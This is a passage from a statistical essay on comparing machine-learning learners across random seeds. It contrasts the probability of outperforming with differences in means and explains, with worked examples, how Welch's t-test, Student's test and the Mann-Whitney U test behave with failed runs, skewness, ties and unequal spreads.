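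The formula assumes that every run of A is compared with every run of B, but the rule uses only the 29 pairs and so has less information. If A's true chance of winning a pair is exactly 0.75, A gets the necessary 20 wins in about 83 per cent of experiments. The rule therefore misses A's advantage in about 17 per cent of experiments instead of the planned 5 per cent.

Pairing also changes what P(A>B) measures. Suppose A beats B by 0.2 points on every split, but the choice of split shifts both scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. A wins every comparison on the same split, so the paired P(A>B) is 1, but it would win only about 53 per cent of comparisons between runs on different random splits. The difference in expected score is 0.2 points either way. A reported P(A>B) is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher paired the runs.

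To measure error rates, Bouthillier and colleagues simulated experiments with 50 runs per learner. They drew the scores from normal distributions with spreads measured on their five tasks.

| Rule for declaring A better | False positives | Meaningful improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each learner | about 10% | about 75% |
| Difference of averages above a fixed cut-off | below 5% | about 90% |
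| Probability of outperforming, threshold 0.75 | about 5% | about 30% |

Comparing averages appears to work very badly here mainly because of the cut-off, which was set at about two standard deviations to match the average size of published improvements. For normal scores with equal spreads, a lead of two standard deviations corresponds to a P(A>B) of 0.92, while the 0.75 threshold corresponds to a lead of 0.95 standard deviations. Improvements between 0.95 and about two standard deviations therefore counted as meaningful but were too small to meet the cut-off for averages.

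Bouthillier and colleagues note that a t-test sets its cut-off from the observed variance and the number of runs, which gives better control over misses. Their figures are therefore not evidence against Welch's t-test. The figures also give no reason to prefer either Δ or P(A>B), because the two always agree on the winner when scores are normal.

### When the two disagree

In the eight-run example, the two means are equal, but B wins 56 of the 64 comparisons between single runs. That is a win rate of 0.875, well above the 0.75 threshold. B loses only the eight comparisons that involve its failed run.

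P(A>B) can fail to rank three learners. Suppose each learner below gets one of its three scores with equal probability.

| Learner | Possible scores | Mean | Median | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 4 | B |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | 6 | C |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 5 | A |

A's 9 beats all three of B's scores, and its 2 and 4 each beat B's 1, so A wins five of the nine pairings. B also wins five of nine against C, and C wins five of nine against A. All three means are 5, so comparing means gives a three-way tie, but pairwise comparisons by P(A>B) put A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A.

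Comparing means can't produce a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each learner gets a single number and numbers have an order. *A transitive test is a test for a univariate parameter* (2015) argues that, apart from some exotic mathematical exceptions, any test that never produces a cycle must compare one number per distribution.

Mathematicians have studied such cycles as dice games. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, trace a similar set of three-sided dice to Moon and Moser. They also give the highest possible value for the weakest winning probability in a cycle. With three independent dice, it is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. With four it is 2/3, and as the number of dice grows it approaches 3/4 without reaching it.

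So if every claimed win had a true P(A>B) of at least 0.75 between independent runs, no cycle could occur among any number of learners. This supports the threshold of Bouthillier and colleagues, but their rule does not guarantee that cycles are absent, because learners can pass it with a true probability below 0.75.

Cycles are probably rare in practice. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) reports that for many-sided dice with faces drawn at random from a uniform distribution, the die with the larger sum, and so the higher mean, nearly always wins more often. But *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio* (2023) reports a cycle in a randomised medical trial with 25,371 participants, using a measure that divides wins by losses.

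One remedy, which *Success-Odds* (2020) describes, is to compare each distribution with a mixture of all of them. In the example, A, B and C all score exactly 0.5 against the mixture, so they tie. Another is the *probability of dominance* in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, the chance that a method comes first when all of them compete at once. It is 10/27 each for A and B and 7/27 for C, even though C beats A head to head. Both remedies give an order, but the order of two methods can depend on which others are in the study.

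### Why P(A>B) is not a comparison of medians

Reimers and Gurevych describe the choice between their definitions as a choice between means and medians. Many people believe that the Mann-Whitney test compares medians, but Hart (2001), in *Mann-Whitney test is not just a test of medians*, calls this "not strictly true", because the test also responds to differences in shape and spread.

The three learners are a counterexample. A has the lowest median, 4, and B has the highest, 6, yet A beats B more than half the time.

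When there are no ties, a P(A>B) above 0.5 means that the median of the *differences* X_A − X_B is positive. For A and B, the nine possible differences are −6, −4, −4, −2, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 8, whose median is 1. But the difference between the two medians is 4 − 6 = −2. The mean of the differences, however, always equals the difference between the means.

The Mann-Whitney U test can safely be read as a comparison of medians if the two distributions have the same shape and differ only by a shift, a condition that both *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* and *Analyzing lognormal data* state. The means then differ by the same shift, so it makes no difference which of the three quantities one compares. Comparisons between learner families rarely meet this condition. For comparing medians, it is better to estimate them directly, although a median can stay the same while nearly half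 the runs fail.

### What each quantity leaves out

An objection to P(A>B) is that it counts a win by 0.001 as much as a win by 50 points. *Rock, paper, scissors, Wilcoxon test* (2013) illustrates this with a medical example. If a treatment helps some patients and harms others, and nobody can tell in advance which, then judging it requires knowing how much patients gain or lose as well as how many are in each group. The same applies to a network that usually wins by a little and sometimes collapses.

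I find no good general reply to this objection.

The objection holds when the size of a gain matters, and a high P(A>B) should then be reported with an estimate of Δ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting the average probability of improvement as a supplement to a robust average of the scores.

The mean has a related weakness, because it gives every point on the scale equal value. Suppose one learner always ends at a perplexity of 20, while another ends at 10 or 32 with equal probability. Lower perplexity is better, so the first learner has the better mean, 20 against 21. But many researchers report the logarithm of perplexity, and then the second has the better mean, 2.88 against 3.00. P(A>B) is 0.5 on both scales, because taking logarithms never changes which of two runs is better. Comparing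 means therefore makes sense only on a scale where a point is worth about the same everywhere.

A more common complaint about the mean is that one failed run can dominate it. In the eight-run example, a single run lowers B's mean by 0.85 points. If the error measure is unbounded, there is no limit to how far one run can shift the mean. By contrast, P(A>B) can change by at most the fraction of runs that fail, however bad the failures are.

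This is a flaw in the mean only if the failures don't matter in practice. They do matter to a user who keeps retraining the network, so the mean should include them. Eight runs give a poor estimate of their effect on the mean. More runs would improve that estimate, whereas switching to P(A>B) changes the question.

The objection is stronger when the recorded score exaggerates the damage. A diverged forecaster may have a squared error in the millions, although its user would notice and fall back on last month's figure. Capping the error at that of the fallback before averaging gives a mean closer to the real cost. (Trimmed means, which drop the most extreme runs, go further and can hide failures altogether.)

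Agarwal and colleagues also warn that outliers can dominate a mean, but they average over different tasks, such as 26 Atari games. One game can dominate that average because its points are scaled to give unusually large scores, whereas a failed run on a single task is a real result of the learner's training.

### Matching the quantity to the purpose

In the earlier example, one learner always scores 0.60, and its rival scores 0.80 in 60 per cent of runs and 0.09 in the rest.

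The difference in expected score is the right measure for a team that retrains its model every week and benefits from every point. Over ten retrainings, the rival has the higher total only if at least eight of its runs succeed, which happens 17 per cent of the time. Because the steady learner has the higher mean, it becomes almost certain to have the higher total as the number of retrainings grows.

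A team that trains once and deploys the result has no later runs to make up for a bad one. If only coming out ahead matters, as in a contest with a single winner, P(A>B) is exactly the chance that choosing A gives the better model, and B is the right choice because it wins 60 per cent of the time. Most deployments are not contests, so the size of the difference matters too, even for a single run. Choosing B over A gives a 60 per cent chance of gaining 0.20 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 0.51, and whether to accept that risk depends on what those amounts are worth to the team.

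Where a bad run can do harm, the failure rate deserves separate attention. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the popular algorithm PPO under 100 seeds on a pendulum swing-up task, and 30 per cent of the runs failed. The range within one standard deviation of the mean did not include the failed group. They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which does show such failures.

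Tanaka and Mahmood add that bad runs matter most in online reinforcement learning, where the system acts while it is still learning. Supervised training usually happens offline, so a team can inspect the model before anyone uses it.

If the team can spot failed runs and train again, it will deploy only successful runs, so both quantities should be calculated from those alone. In the eight-run example, B is then better in both senses. Retraining takes extra computation, though, and if one run in eight fails, B needs an average of about 1.14 training runs for each usable model.

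This works only if the team can recognise a failure without looking at the test score, such as from the training loss or separate validation data. The team also has to fix the rule for discarding runs beforehand and apply it to both learners. Otherwise, discarding failures turns into picking favourable seeds.

Discarding failures is also different from keeping only the best run. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) points out that if the aim is to compare the best model each architecture can produce, as on a leaderboard, varying the seed mostly generates models that are not the best. Neither Δ nor P(A>B) over seeds measures how those best models compare.

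## Welch's t-test: how it works and what it assumes

Welch's t-test divides the observed difference between two learners' mean scores by the standard error of that difference. A gap of one point is strong evidence if the standard error is 0.2 and very weak evidence if it is 2.

### The statistic and its degrees of freedom

For learners A and B, the statistic is

t = (x̄_B − x̄_A) / SE, with SE = √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B).

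Here x̄_A is the mean score of A's runs, n_A is the number of runs and s_A² is their variance, the square of their standard deviation. The symbols for B are defined the same way for B's runs. If higher scores are better, a positive t favours B.

Each term s²/n is the squared standard error of one learner's mean. The formula adds these terms, even though it subtracts the means, because random variation across seeds in either mean shifts the difference and the two sets of runs are independent.

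If the researcher knew the true variances and the scores were normal, t would follow a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, and values beyond ±1.96 would occur 5 per cent of the time. In practice the researcher estimates the standard error from the same few runs as the means, and sometimes the estimate is much too small, which makes t too large. The t-distribution allows for this with heavier tails. Its *degrees of freedom* express how precisely the runs determine the standard error. The 5 per cent limits are ±2.14 with 14 degrees of freedom, ±2.36 with 7 and ±4.30 with 2.

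Welch's test calculates the degrees of freedom, ν, from the data. Writing v_A for s_A²/n_A and v_B for s_B²/n_B, the Welch-Satterthwaite formula is

ν = (v_A + v_B)² / [v_A²/(n_A − 1) + v_B²/(n_B − 1)].

The formula comes from matching two variances. If the scores are normal, the estimate v_A has a variance of about 2v_A²/(n_A − 1) across repeated experiments, and likewise for v_B. A single variance estimate of size v_A + v_B with ν degrees of freedom would have a variance of 2(v_A + v_B)²/ν. Setting this equal to the sum of the variances of v_A and v_B and solving for ν gives the formula. The result is an approximation, and Knopov and Shvai point out that no exact test of this form exists when the variances may differ.

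The value of ν lies between the smaller of n_A − 1 and n_B − 1 and the total n_A + n_B − 2. It reaches the total when both learners have the same variance and the same number of runs. If nearly all the uncertainty comes from one learner's runs, ν is close to that learner's number of runs minus one.

### Student's test pools the variances

The older t-test, which William Gosset published under the name "Student", assumes that both learners have the same true variance. It therefore combines the two samples into one estimate,

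s_p² = [(n_A − 1)s_A² + (n_B − 1)s_B²] / (n_A + n_B − 2),

and uses s_p√(1/n_A + 1/n_B) as the standard error, with n_A + n_B − 2 degrees of freedom. Bittmann (2025), in *Same or different?*, gives a factor of two as the largest difference in variance that people generally accept for this test. In the eight-run example, the variances are 0.06 for the boosted trees and 5.82 for the network, a factor of 97.

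With equal numbers of runs, the two formulas give the same standard error and the same t, and only the degrees of freedom differ. With unequal numbers, their results can differ greatly. The table uses the two variances from the example and varies the numbers of runs. The last two columns show how far a 95 per cent interval extends on either side of the observed difference.

| Runs of A (stable) | Runs of B (unstable) | Welch's SE | Student's SE | Welch's interval | Student's interval |
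|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.86 | ±2.02 | ±1.84 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.85 | 0.37 | ±2.02 | ±0.75 |
| 8 | 40 | 0.39 | 0.86 | ±0.79 | ±1.73 |

The middle row is the dangerous case and also the most natural design, because boosted trees often take little compute to run and networks take a lot. A's forty consistent scores pull the pooled variance down, so Student's formula greatly overstates the precision of B's mean, which comes from only eight highly variable runs. In the last row, the formula understates that precision, and Student's test would miss differences that the data could reveal.

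Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test because two different algorithms rarely have equal variances. Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) recommend it as the default in psychology because it loses little power when the variances are equal. R runs Welch's test by default, but users of Python's SciPy library have to set `equal_var=False` to get it.

### The eight-run example with and without the failed run

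Both learners in the example have a mean of 84.45. The squared standard error is 0.06/8 + 5.82/8 = 0.0075 + 0.7275 = 0.735, so the standard error is 0.857. A's runs contribute only 1 per cent of the squared standard error. The formula gives about 7.1 degrees of freedom, barely more than the 7 from B's eight runs alone. Since the means are equal, t is 0 and the p-value is 1.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is (x̄_B − x̄_A) ± t* × SE, where t* is the two-sided 5 per cent critical value of the t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Here t* is 2.36, so the interval runs from about −2.0 to +2.0 points.

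Deleting B's failed run (78.5), one of the sixteen runs, raises B's mean to 85.3 and reduces its variance to 0.047. The difference in means is then 0.85, with a standard error of 0.119, so t is about 7.1 with 13 degrees of freedom. The p-value drops from 1 to below 0.0001, and the interval becomes 0.59 to 1.11 in B's favour.

A much worse failure would hardly have changed the test's result. If the failed run had scored 0 instead of 78.5, B's mean would have been almost ten points below A's, but t would have been only −0.92. If one run lies D points below the other n − 1 runs of its learner, and D is far larger than the rest of the spread, the failure lowers the mean by D/n but also makes the standard error about D/n. As D grows, t therefore approaches −1. A single extreme failure can hide a difference in either direction, but it cannot produce a significant one by itself.

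Several failed runs can produce a significant result. If k of n runs fail and the learner is compared with a stable one that otherwise scores the same, t approaches −√(k(n − 1)/(n − k)). For eight runs, this gives −1.5 with two failures, −2.0 with three and −2.6 with four, so half the runs have to fail before t exceeds the significance threshold of about 2.36 in magnitude. Because Welch's test can miss an unreliable learner, the number of failures is worth reporting separately. Knopov and Shvai call the frequency of failed runs "an estimand of its own", meaning a quantity to estimate separately from the mean.

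### Whether to delete a failed run

Deleting a failed run is legitimate when the learner did not cause the failure. A full disk, a corrupted data file or a mistyped setting means the run never carried out the training procedure under study. The run should be repeated with the same seed, because a new seed would give that learner an extra draw. Repeating it also helps check the cause. If the same seed collapses again on the same machine, the learner is almost certainly responsible.

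In *Robust tests should be the default, not the backup*, Höfler (2026) similarly distinguishes outliers, which come from another population and should be excluded, from extreme values, which come from the same population and should stay in the analysis without dominating it. A run that diverges because of its seed is an extreme value.

The second half of that advice is harder to accept for seeds. Höfler illustrates it with two simulated groups of 30, in which 5 per cent of values in one group and 15 per cent in the other receive a large random addition averaging 5. An ordinary regression, equivalent here to Student's test, finds a group difference of 1.26 with a p-value of 0.012. A robust regression, which gives extreme values less weight, finds a difference of 0.36 with a p-value of 0.307. Höfler prefers the robust result, which is no evidence for an effect. But the true means differ by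 0.5 in this simulation because one group has more extreme values. If each group were a learner's runs and the extreme values were failed runs with high error, the robust regression would have given less weight to the failures that made one learner worse.

A researcher may still want to know how the successful runs compare. An honest report would then include both B's lead of 0.85 points when training succeeded, with an interval of 0.59 to 1.11, and the fact that one of B's eight runs failed. Publishing only the lead as B's performance would be misleading. Colas and colleagues complain that some papers average only the best-performing runs, and dropping failures without saying so is a milder form of the same practice. This can happen by accident, because a diverged run may have no numerical score and data-analysis software often skips missing values when it calculates a mean.

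### What has to be normal

Introductory textbooks often say that a t-test requires normally distributed observations. *Parametric versus non-parametric statistics in the analysis of randomized trials* (Vickers, 2005) quotes one that tells readers to switch to a non-parametric method if the raw data are not normal. Colas and colleagues also list normal, or at least bell-shaped, data among the assumptions.

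Normally distributed scores are sufficient for Welch's t-test, but the test can work well without them. It needs a reasonably accurate standard error and a difference between the two sample means that is nearly normal over repeated experiments. Knopov and Shvai therefore state the normality assumption for the means of the runs and do not specify the distribution of single scores.

The mean of several scores can be nearly normally distributed even when the individual scores are not. According to the central limit theorem, if runs are independent and their scores have a finite variance, the distribution of their mean approaches a normal distribution as the number of runs grows. With more runs, high and low scores can offset one another in more combinations, so the shape of the original distribution matters less.

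If a version of learner B fails under one seed in twenty, losing 6.8 points each time, the mean of eight runs is far from normally distributed. It falls close to 85.3 in 66 per cent of experiments (no failures), close to 84.45 in 28 per cent (one failure) and close to 83.6 in 5 per cent (two), with almost nothing in between. With 800 runs, each failure lowers the mean by only 0.0085 points, so the separate peaks merge into a roughly bell-shaped curve.

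Skewness measures the progress. If single scores have skewness γ, the mean of n runs has skewness γ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. B's scores in this version have a skewness of about −4, so the mean of eight runs has a skewness of about −1.4 and the mean of 800 about −0.14. Knopov and Shvai measured a milder skewness of −1.80 in the accuracies of a small image classifier trained under 1,000 seeds. The mean of eight such runs would have a skewness of −0.64 and the mean of 50 about −0.25.

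Subtracting one mean from the other can remove much of what remains. Vickers gives the example of a die. A single throw is equally likely to show any number from 1 to 6, but the difference between two throws has a peak at zero and thin ends. In data from a headache trial, patients' severity scores after treatment had a skewness of 1.62, while the change from before treatment had a skewness of only 0.35. For two sample means, the skewness of the difference is

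[(γ_B/√n_B)v_B^(3/2) − (γ_A/√n_A)v_A^(3/2)] / (v_A + v_B)^(3/2).

If both learners have the same skewness, variance and number of runs, the two terms cancel. If the variances are equal and both learners have a skewness of 2, but A has 40 runs and B has eight, the skewness of the difference in means is about 0.5 in magnitude, not much less than the 0.7 of B's mean alone.

Cancellation barely helps when a stable learner is compared with an unstable one, even with equal numbers of runs, because v_A is too small to offset much. Comparing a learner with itself is the most favourable case, so a test that passes this check may still do worse on two learners whose score distributions have different shapes.

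Skewness also affects the standard error, because it makes the sample mean and sample standard deviation correlated (Politis, 2016). The correlation is positive if the long tail is on the high side and negative if it is on the low side, as with learner B's accuracies. For the exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2, the correlation is about 0.7 and does not shrink as the sample grows. With 30 observations from this distribution, the lower 2.5 per cent limit of t is −2.84, compared with −2.04 under the t-distribution. The t-distribution is still valid in large samples, because the sample standard deviation is then so close to its true value that its errors no longer matter.

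Heavy tails make the standard error less reliable than the degrees of freedom imply. Politis calculates that the sample variance of exponential data is about four times as variable as it would be for normal data.

For learner B, these two errors reinforce each other, because an experiment with no failed seeds gives a mean that is too high and a standard error that is too small. The seven successful runs in the example gave an interval of 0.59 to 1.11 for B's lead over A. If one seed in twenty fails, the true lead is about 0.51, which is below that interval. At that failure rate, seven random seeds would include no failure 70 per cent of the time.

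So no single number of runs is always enough for the central limit theorem's normal approximation to be accurate. Hesterberg (2008), in *It's Time To Retire the "n >= 30" rule*, calculates that a t interval for the mean of exponential data needs more than 5,000 observations before its miss rate on each side is close to the intended 2.5 per cent. His standard is strict, since he requires each rate to be within a tenth of its intended value. He also considers a single mean, whereas skewness can cancel in the difference between two means.

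The strongest criticism of Welch's test concerns skewed data with unequal sample sizes. Curtis (2024), in *Default t test in R is Welch's test, not Student's*, warns that R's default can be "very problematic" and refers to his own paper, which finds Welch's test more sensitive than Student's to realistic violations of its assumptions. The dataset description for *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test* (2025) also reports too many false positives under these conditions. A likely reason is that Welch's test estimates the smaller sample's variance from that sample alone, whereas Student's test pools both samples. Pooling helps if both samples come from the same distribution, but it usually does not help when comparing a forest with a network, as the 40-run example showed.

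According to the same description, equal means with unequal variances are an implausible null hypothesis. Two learners are unlikely to have exactly equal means, but they fairly often have close means with different spreads. On the transformer-temperature data, the mean errors of NLinear and TSMixer differed by half a per cent, while one standard deviation was almost three times the other. A confidence interval also needs the right standard error, whether or not the null hypothesis is plausible. The criticism is a good reason to give both learners the same number of runs when their spreads are similar, but it only weakly supports pooling their variances.

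### When one learner never varies

If A always scores a, as boosted trees without row or column sampling do, then s_A² is zero and Welch's formulas reduce to

t = (x̄_B − a) / (s_B/√n_B), with n_B − 1 degrees of freedom.

This is the one-sample t-test of whether B's mean equals the fixed number a. One run of A is enough to obtain a, and the test otherwise uses only B's runs. If software fails to calculate a variance from A's single score, as it may, the researcher can run the one-sample test directly.

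Student's test goes wrong here because its pooled standard error can shrink even when no information is added. Copying A's score 100 times and comparing the copies with B's eight runs from the example would cut the pooled standard error to 0.23, while Welch's standard error would stay at 0.85.

*The Latent Bridge* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, uses Welch's test if both sets of scores vary and switches to the Mann-Whitney test if one has zero variance. The switch is unnecessary, since Welch's statistic is still defined when only one variance is zero, and it changes what is tested from the difference in means to the probability that one agent outperforms the other. Zero variance is a better reason for caution when it comes from a few runs of a learner that uses the seed. Three identical accuracies on a small test set may be a coincidence, and Welch's formula would then treat a noisy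 mean as exact.

If both variances are zero, the standard error is zero and t is undefined. This does not matter for two truly deterministic learners, because their scores on that dataset either differ or do not, and *The Latent Bridge* rightly reports such comparisons without a p-value. Both variances can also be zero by chance when there are very few runs. When Knopov and Shvai repeatedly drew two runs per side from 25 fine-tuned language models, the two runs on each side had equal accuracies in up to 1% of draws.

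### An interval in the units of the score

The confidence interval is often more informative than the p-value. In the eight-run example, the interval shows that the data are compatible with a two-point lead for either learner, whereas the p-value of 1 could be mistaken for proof that they are equal. Bittmann recommends intervals for this reason. The interval also shows whether the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level, since a 95 per cent interval excludes zero exactly when the p-value is below 0.05.

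Knopov and Shvai give a real example with two runs per training method. The methods' mean AUC scores differed by a seemingly negligible 0.0056, but the standard error of the difference was 0.0080 with only 1.2 degrees of freedom. The 90 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.032 to +0.043, so the runs were compatible with a practically important advantage for either method.

Researchers can also choose the units in which they compare models. *Ablating Design Choices for Protein Ensemble Generators Across Structural Regimes* (2026) compares model variants trained with three seeds against a base model trained with five. It takes the logarithm of each error before averaging, so a difference of −0.05 means an error about 4.9 per cent lower. The squared standard error of the difference includes Welch's two terms for seeds and a third for variation between proteins, and the degrees of freedom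 include a matching term. As a check, the study split the base model's five seeds into groups of three and two and compared them as if they were different models. None of these comparisons showed a difference.

An interval also helps to decide which learner to run more. If the example's variances are about right, narrowing the interval to ±0.5 points would take 93 runs of each learner, or 186 in total. But nearly all the uncertainty comes from the network, so the eight existing runs of the boosted trees and a total of about 105 network runs would give the same precision with only about 113 runs.

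## The Mann-Whitney U test: how it works and what it assumes

The Mann-Whitney U test compares every run of one learner with every run of the other and counts the wins, regardless of their size. In the eight-run example, B's failed run has the same effect on the test whether it scores 78.5 or 0.

### Counting wins over all pairs

For n_A runs of learner A and n_B runs of learner B, the statistic for B is

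U_B = (number of pairs in which B scores higher) + ½ × (number of tied pairs).

U_A counts A's wins in the same way, and U_A and U_B add up to n_A n_B, the number of pairs. Dividing U_B by n_A n_B gives B's share of the wins, which is an unbiased estimate of P(B>A) whatever the shapes of the two distributions. Most of the test's problems come from the variance of this estimate. Nowak, Pauly and Brunner (2022) remark in *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* that statisticians broadly agree on the estimate but not on how to calculate its variance.

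Software usually gets U from ranks. It sorts all the scores together, numbers them from the lowest up and adds B's ranks to get R_B. Then

U_B = R_B − n_B(n_B + 1)/2,

where the last term is the rank sum B would have if its runs took all the lowest places. In the eight-run example, B's failed run has rank 1, A's runs have ranks 2 to 9 and B's other runs have ranks 10 to 16. So R_B is 92 and U_B is 92 − 36 = 56, which matches B's earlier count of 56 wins in 64 pairs, or 0.875.

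### From orderings to a p-value

Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger*, proposed U for testing whether two distributions are identical. If they are, and the runs are independent, a run's label (A or B) is unrelated to its rank, so every ordering of the labels is equally likely. With two runs of each learner there are six orderings. Written from lowest score to highest, they are AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BAAB, BABA and BBAA, and B has the higher score in 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0 of the four A-B pairs, respectively.

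Larger samples need a recurrence. Let N(u; n_A, n_B) be the number of orderings in which B wins exactly u pairs. If the top-scoring run belongs to B, it beats all n_A runs of A. If it belongs to A, it adds nothing to B's wins. Removing that run leaves a smaller version of the same problem, so

N(u; n_A, n_B) = N(u − n_A; n_A, n_B − 1) + N(u; n_A − 1, n_B).

Eight runs of each learner have 12,870 orderings. B loses exactly 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 pairs in 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 15 and 22 of them, which makes 67 orderings at least as favourable to B as the observed one. Another 67 favour A as strongly. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 134/12,870, or about 0.010. (Three runs of each have only 20 orderings, so their p-value can't be lower than 0.10.)

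Under the same null hypothesis, U has a mean of n_A n_B/2 and a variance of n_A n_B(n_A + n_B + 1)/12, and its distribution becomes closer to normal as the samples grow. Mann and Whitney found it almost normal at eight observations per group. In the example, the mean is 32 and the standard deviation is 9.5, so 56 wins is 2.52 standard deviations above the mean. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.012, close to the exact one.

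Replacing scores with ranks discards information, but the loss can be small. *Optimal design of the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-test* (2022) cites a large-sample efficiency of 3/π, about 0.955, relative to Student's t-test when the scores are normal with equal variances. Under these conditions, the rank test needs about 5 per cent more runs for the same power.

### Ties

The equal-likelihood argument assumes that no two scores are equal. *Case for omitting tied observations in the two-sample t-test and the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test* states that users often ignore this assumption. Ties are common with small test sets because accuracy can take few values. With 200 test images, for example, it can only change in steps of half a percentage point.

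Busbridge, Sherburn and colleagues (2019) give a rather extreme example in *Relational Graph Attention Networks*. They ran each of their networks for classifying graph nodes under 200 seeds and compared the networks with Mann-Whitney tests. One dataset had 176 labelled cases, of which 140 were used for training and validation. They list 28 test cases, but their accuracies fit 36 (55.55 per cent is 20 out of 36), so each additional correct case raises accuracy by 2.8 points. Their best model had a mean accuracy of 96.86 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.94 points, roughly what one would see if 87 per cent of its runs got 35 cases right and the rest got 34.

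When scores tie, the usual formula overstates the variance of U. The corrected variance is

[n_A n_B(N + 1)/12] × [1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(N³ − N)],

where N is the total number of runs and the sum has one term for each tied value, with t the number of runs that share it. If two models both had that 87 to 13 split, the correction would multiply the variance by 0.34. Leaving it out would make the standard deviation 1.7 times too large, and the test would miss real differences.

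Ties also make the exact count inaccurate. *resampling tutorial 2a*, a notebook on the Python library SciPy, uses Wilcoxon's original data, two groups of eight with a few ties. SciPy's "exact" method does not account for ties and gives a p-value of 0.0148. Computing the p-value from all 12,870 ways of assigning the group labels to the actual scores gives 0.0135. The difference is harmless here, but reassigning the labels is safer when many accuracies are tied.

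### The same scores under Welch's test

The two tests disagree completely about the eight-run example, and changing the failed run shows why.

| Version of the example | Welch's p-value | Mann-Whitney p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All sixteen runs | 1 | 0.010 |
| B's failed run scores 0 instead of 78.5 | 0.39 | 0.010 |
| B's failed run removed | below 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

The observed means are equal, so Welch's test gives no evidence of a difference in means. The Mann-Whitney p-value is smaller because seven of B's eight runs beat all of A's. Both p-values are correctly calculated, but the smaller one doesn't help a researcher who wants to compare expected scores.

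But 0.010 is the probability of an ordering this lopsided *if the two distributions are identical*. They are probably not identical, since B's standard deviation is ten times A's. And 0.010 is not a fair measure of the evidence against the separate hypothesis that P(A>B) = ½.

### Why the test is not assumption-free

The Mann-Whitney U test assumes that the runs are independent, and its p-value is calculated as if both learners had the same distribution of scores, including the same spread. The scores need not be normal or have any other particular shape. Busbridge and colleagues chose the test for this reason, because they did not want to make "any parametric assumptions". *How do my distributions differ?* (Calignano, Perugini and colleagues, 2026) overstates this when it says that for this test "assumptions are not required".

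Suppose A's scores all fall in a narrow band in the middle of B's wide distribution, so that P(A>B) is one half. A run of B then usually scores above all of A's runs or below all of them. This makes U vary more from experiment to experiment than it would if the scores were interleaved, and the standard formula for U's variance doesn't account for the difference.

Nowak and colleagues measured the effect by simulating normal scores with equal means, so that P(A>B) was exactly one half. The table gives their results when B's standard deviation was three times A's. The last column shows results for the Brunner-Munzel test, a rank test that allows for unequal spreads. Its degrees of freedom were calculated as if each sample had two fewer observations.

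| Runs of A (stable) | Runs of B (unstable) | Mann-Whitney false positives | Brunner-Munzel false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7.2% | 4.2% |
| 15 | 15 | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| 30 | 15 | 10.6% | 5.0% |
| 75 | 15 | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| 15 | 75 | 0.6% | 5.1% |

With equal numbers of runs, unequal spreads do only modest harm. As the ratio of the spreads grows, the false-positive rate for large equal samples approaches about 11 per cent, and a comparison of a random forest with a fine-tuned transformer could come near that. Unequal numbers of runs do more harm, in the same direction as for Student's t-test. Many quick runs of the stable learner produce too many false positives. With 75 runs of the stable learner, 15 of the unstable one and a fivefold ratio of spreads, the rate was 17.4 per cent. Many runs of the unstable learner instead make the test miss real differences.

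These rejections are correct if the ordinary test's null hypothesis is that the distributions are identical, since learners with different spreads have different distributions. But a rejection is then nearly useless for choosing a learner, because it may reflect only a difference in spread, and readers already expect a random forest and a transformer to have different score distributions.

Papers often don't clearly distinguish identical distributions from distributions where neither model has the advantage. Busbridge and colleagues take equal populations as the null hypothesis and P(X>Y) > P(Y>X) as the alternative, which leaves out distributions that differ but have P(X>Y) = P(Y>X). Calignano and colleagues state the null hypothesis as a probability of one half that X exceeds Y, but treat it as true only when the distributions are identical. Their simulations include normal distributions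 with equal means and unequal spreads, where this probability is also one half. They count rejections in these cases as power, but under their stated null hypothesis these are false positives.

Excess rejections can also favour the worse learner. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, point out that a test that rejects too often when there is no difference will reject nearly as often when there is a tiny one, and may then report the wrong direction. In the simulation with 75 and 15 runs, the test rejected in 14.6 per cent of experiments, favouring each learner in about half of them. If B were very slightly worse than A, the test would still declare B significantly better in about 7 per cent of experiments, whereas a sound test would do so in at most 2.5 per cent.

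### Medians again

Like many practical guides, *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* describes the Mann-Whitney test as examining differences between medians. The three learners compared earlier show that this description can be wrong when the two distributions differ by more than a shift.

Oku (2026), in *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation*, constructs two groups that each have half their values between 0 and 1 and half between 1 and 2, so both medians are 1. Within each interval, the first group's values are concentrated near the lower end and the second group's near the upper end. A random value from the second group therefore exceeds one from the first about 73 per cent of the time. With enough data, the Mann-Whitney U test will almost certainly reject the null hypothesis, but a report that "the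 medians differ significantly" would be false.

Seed variation can produce this pattern if both learners have a successful and a failed mode, fail equally often, and differ only within each mode.

### When one learner never varies

A deterministic learner, such as boosted trees without row or column sampling, is the extreme case of unequal spread because its score is the same for every seed. A researcher who wants samples of equal size may repeat that score n times and compare the copies with the scores from n runs of a network.

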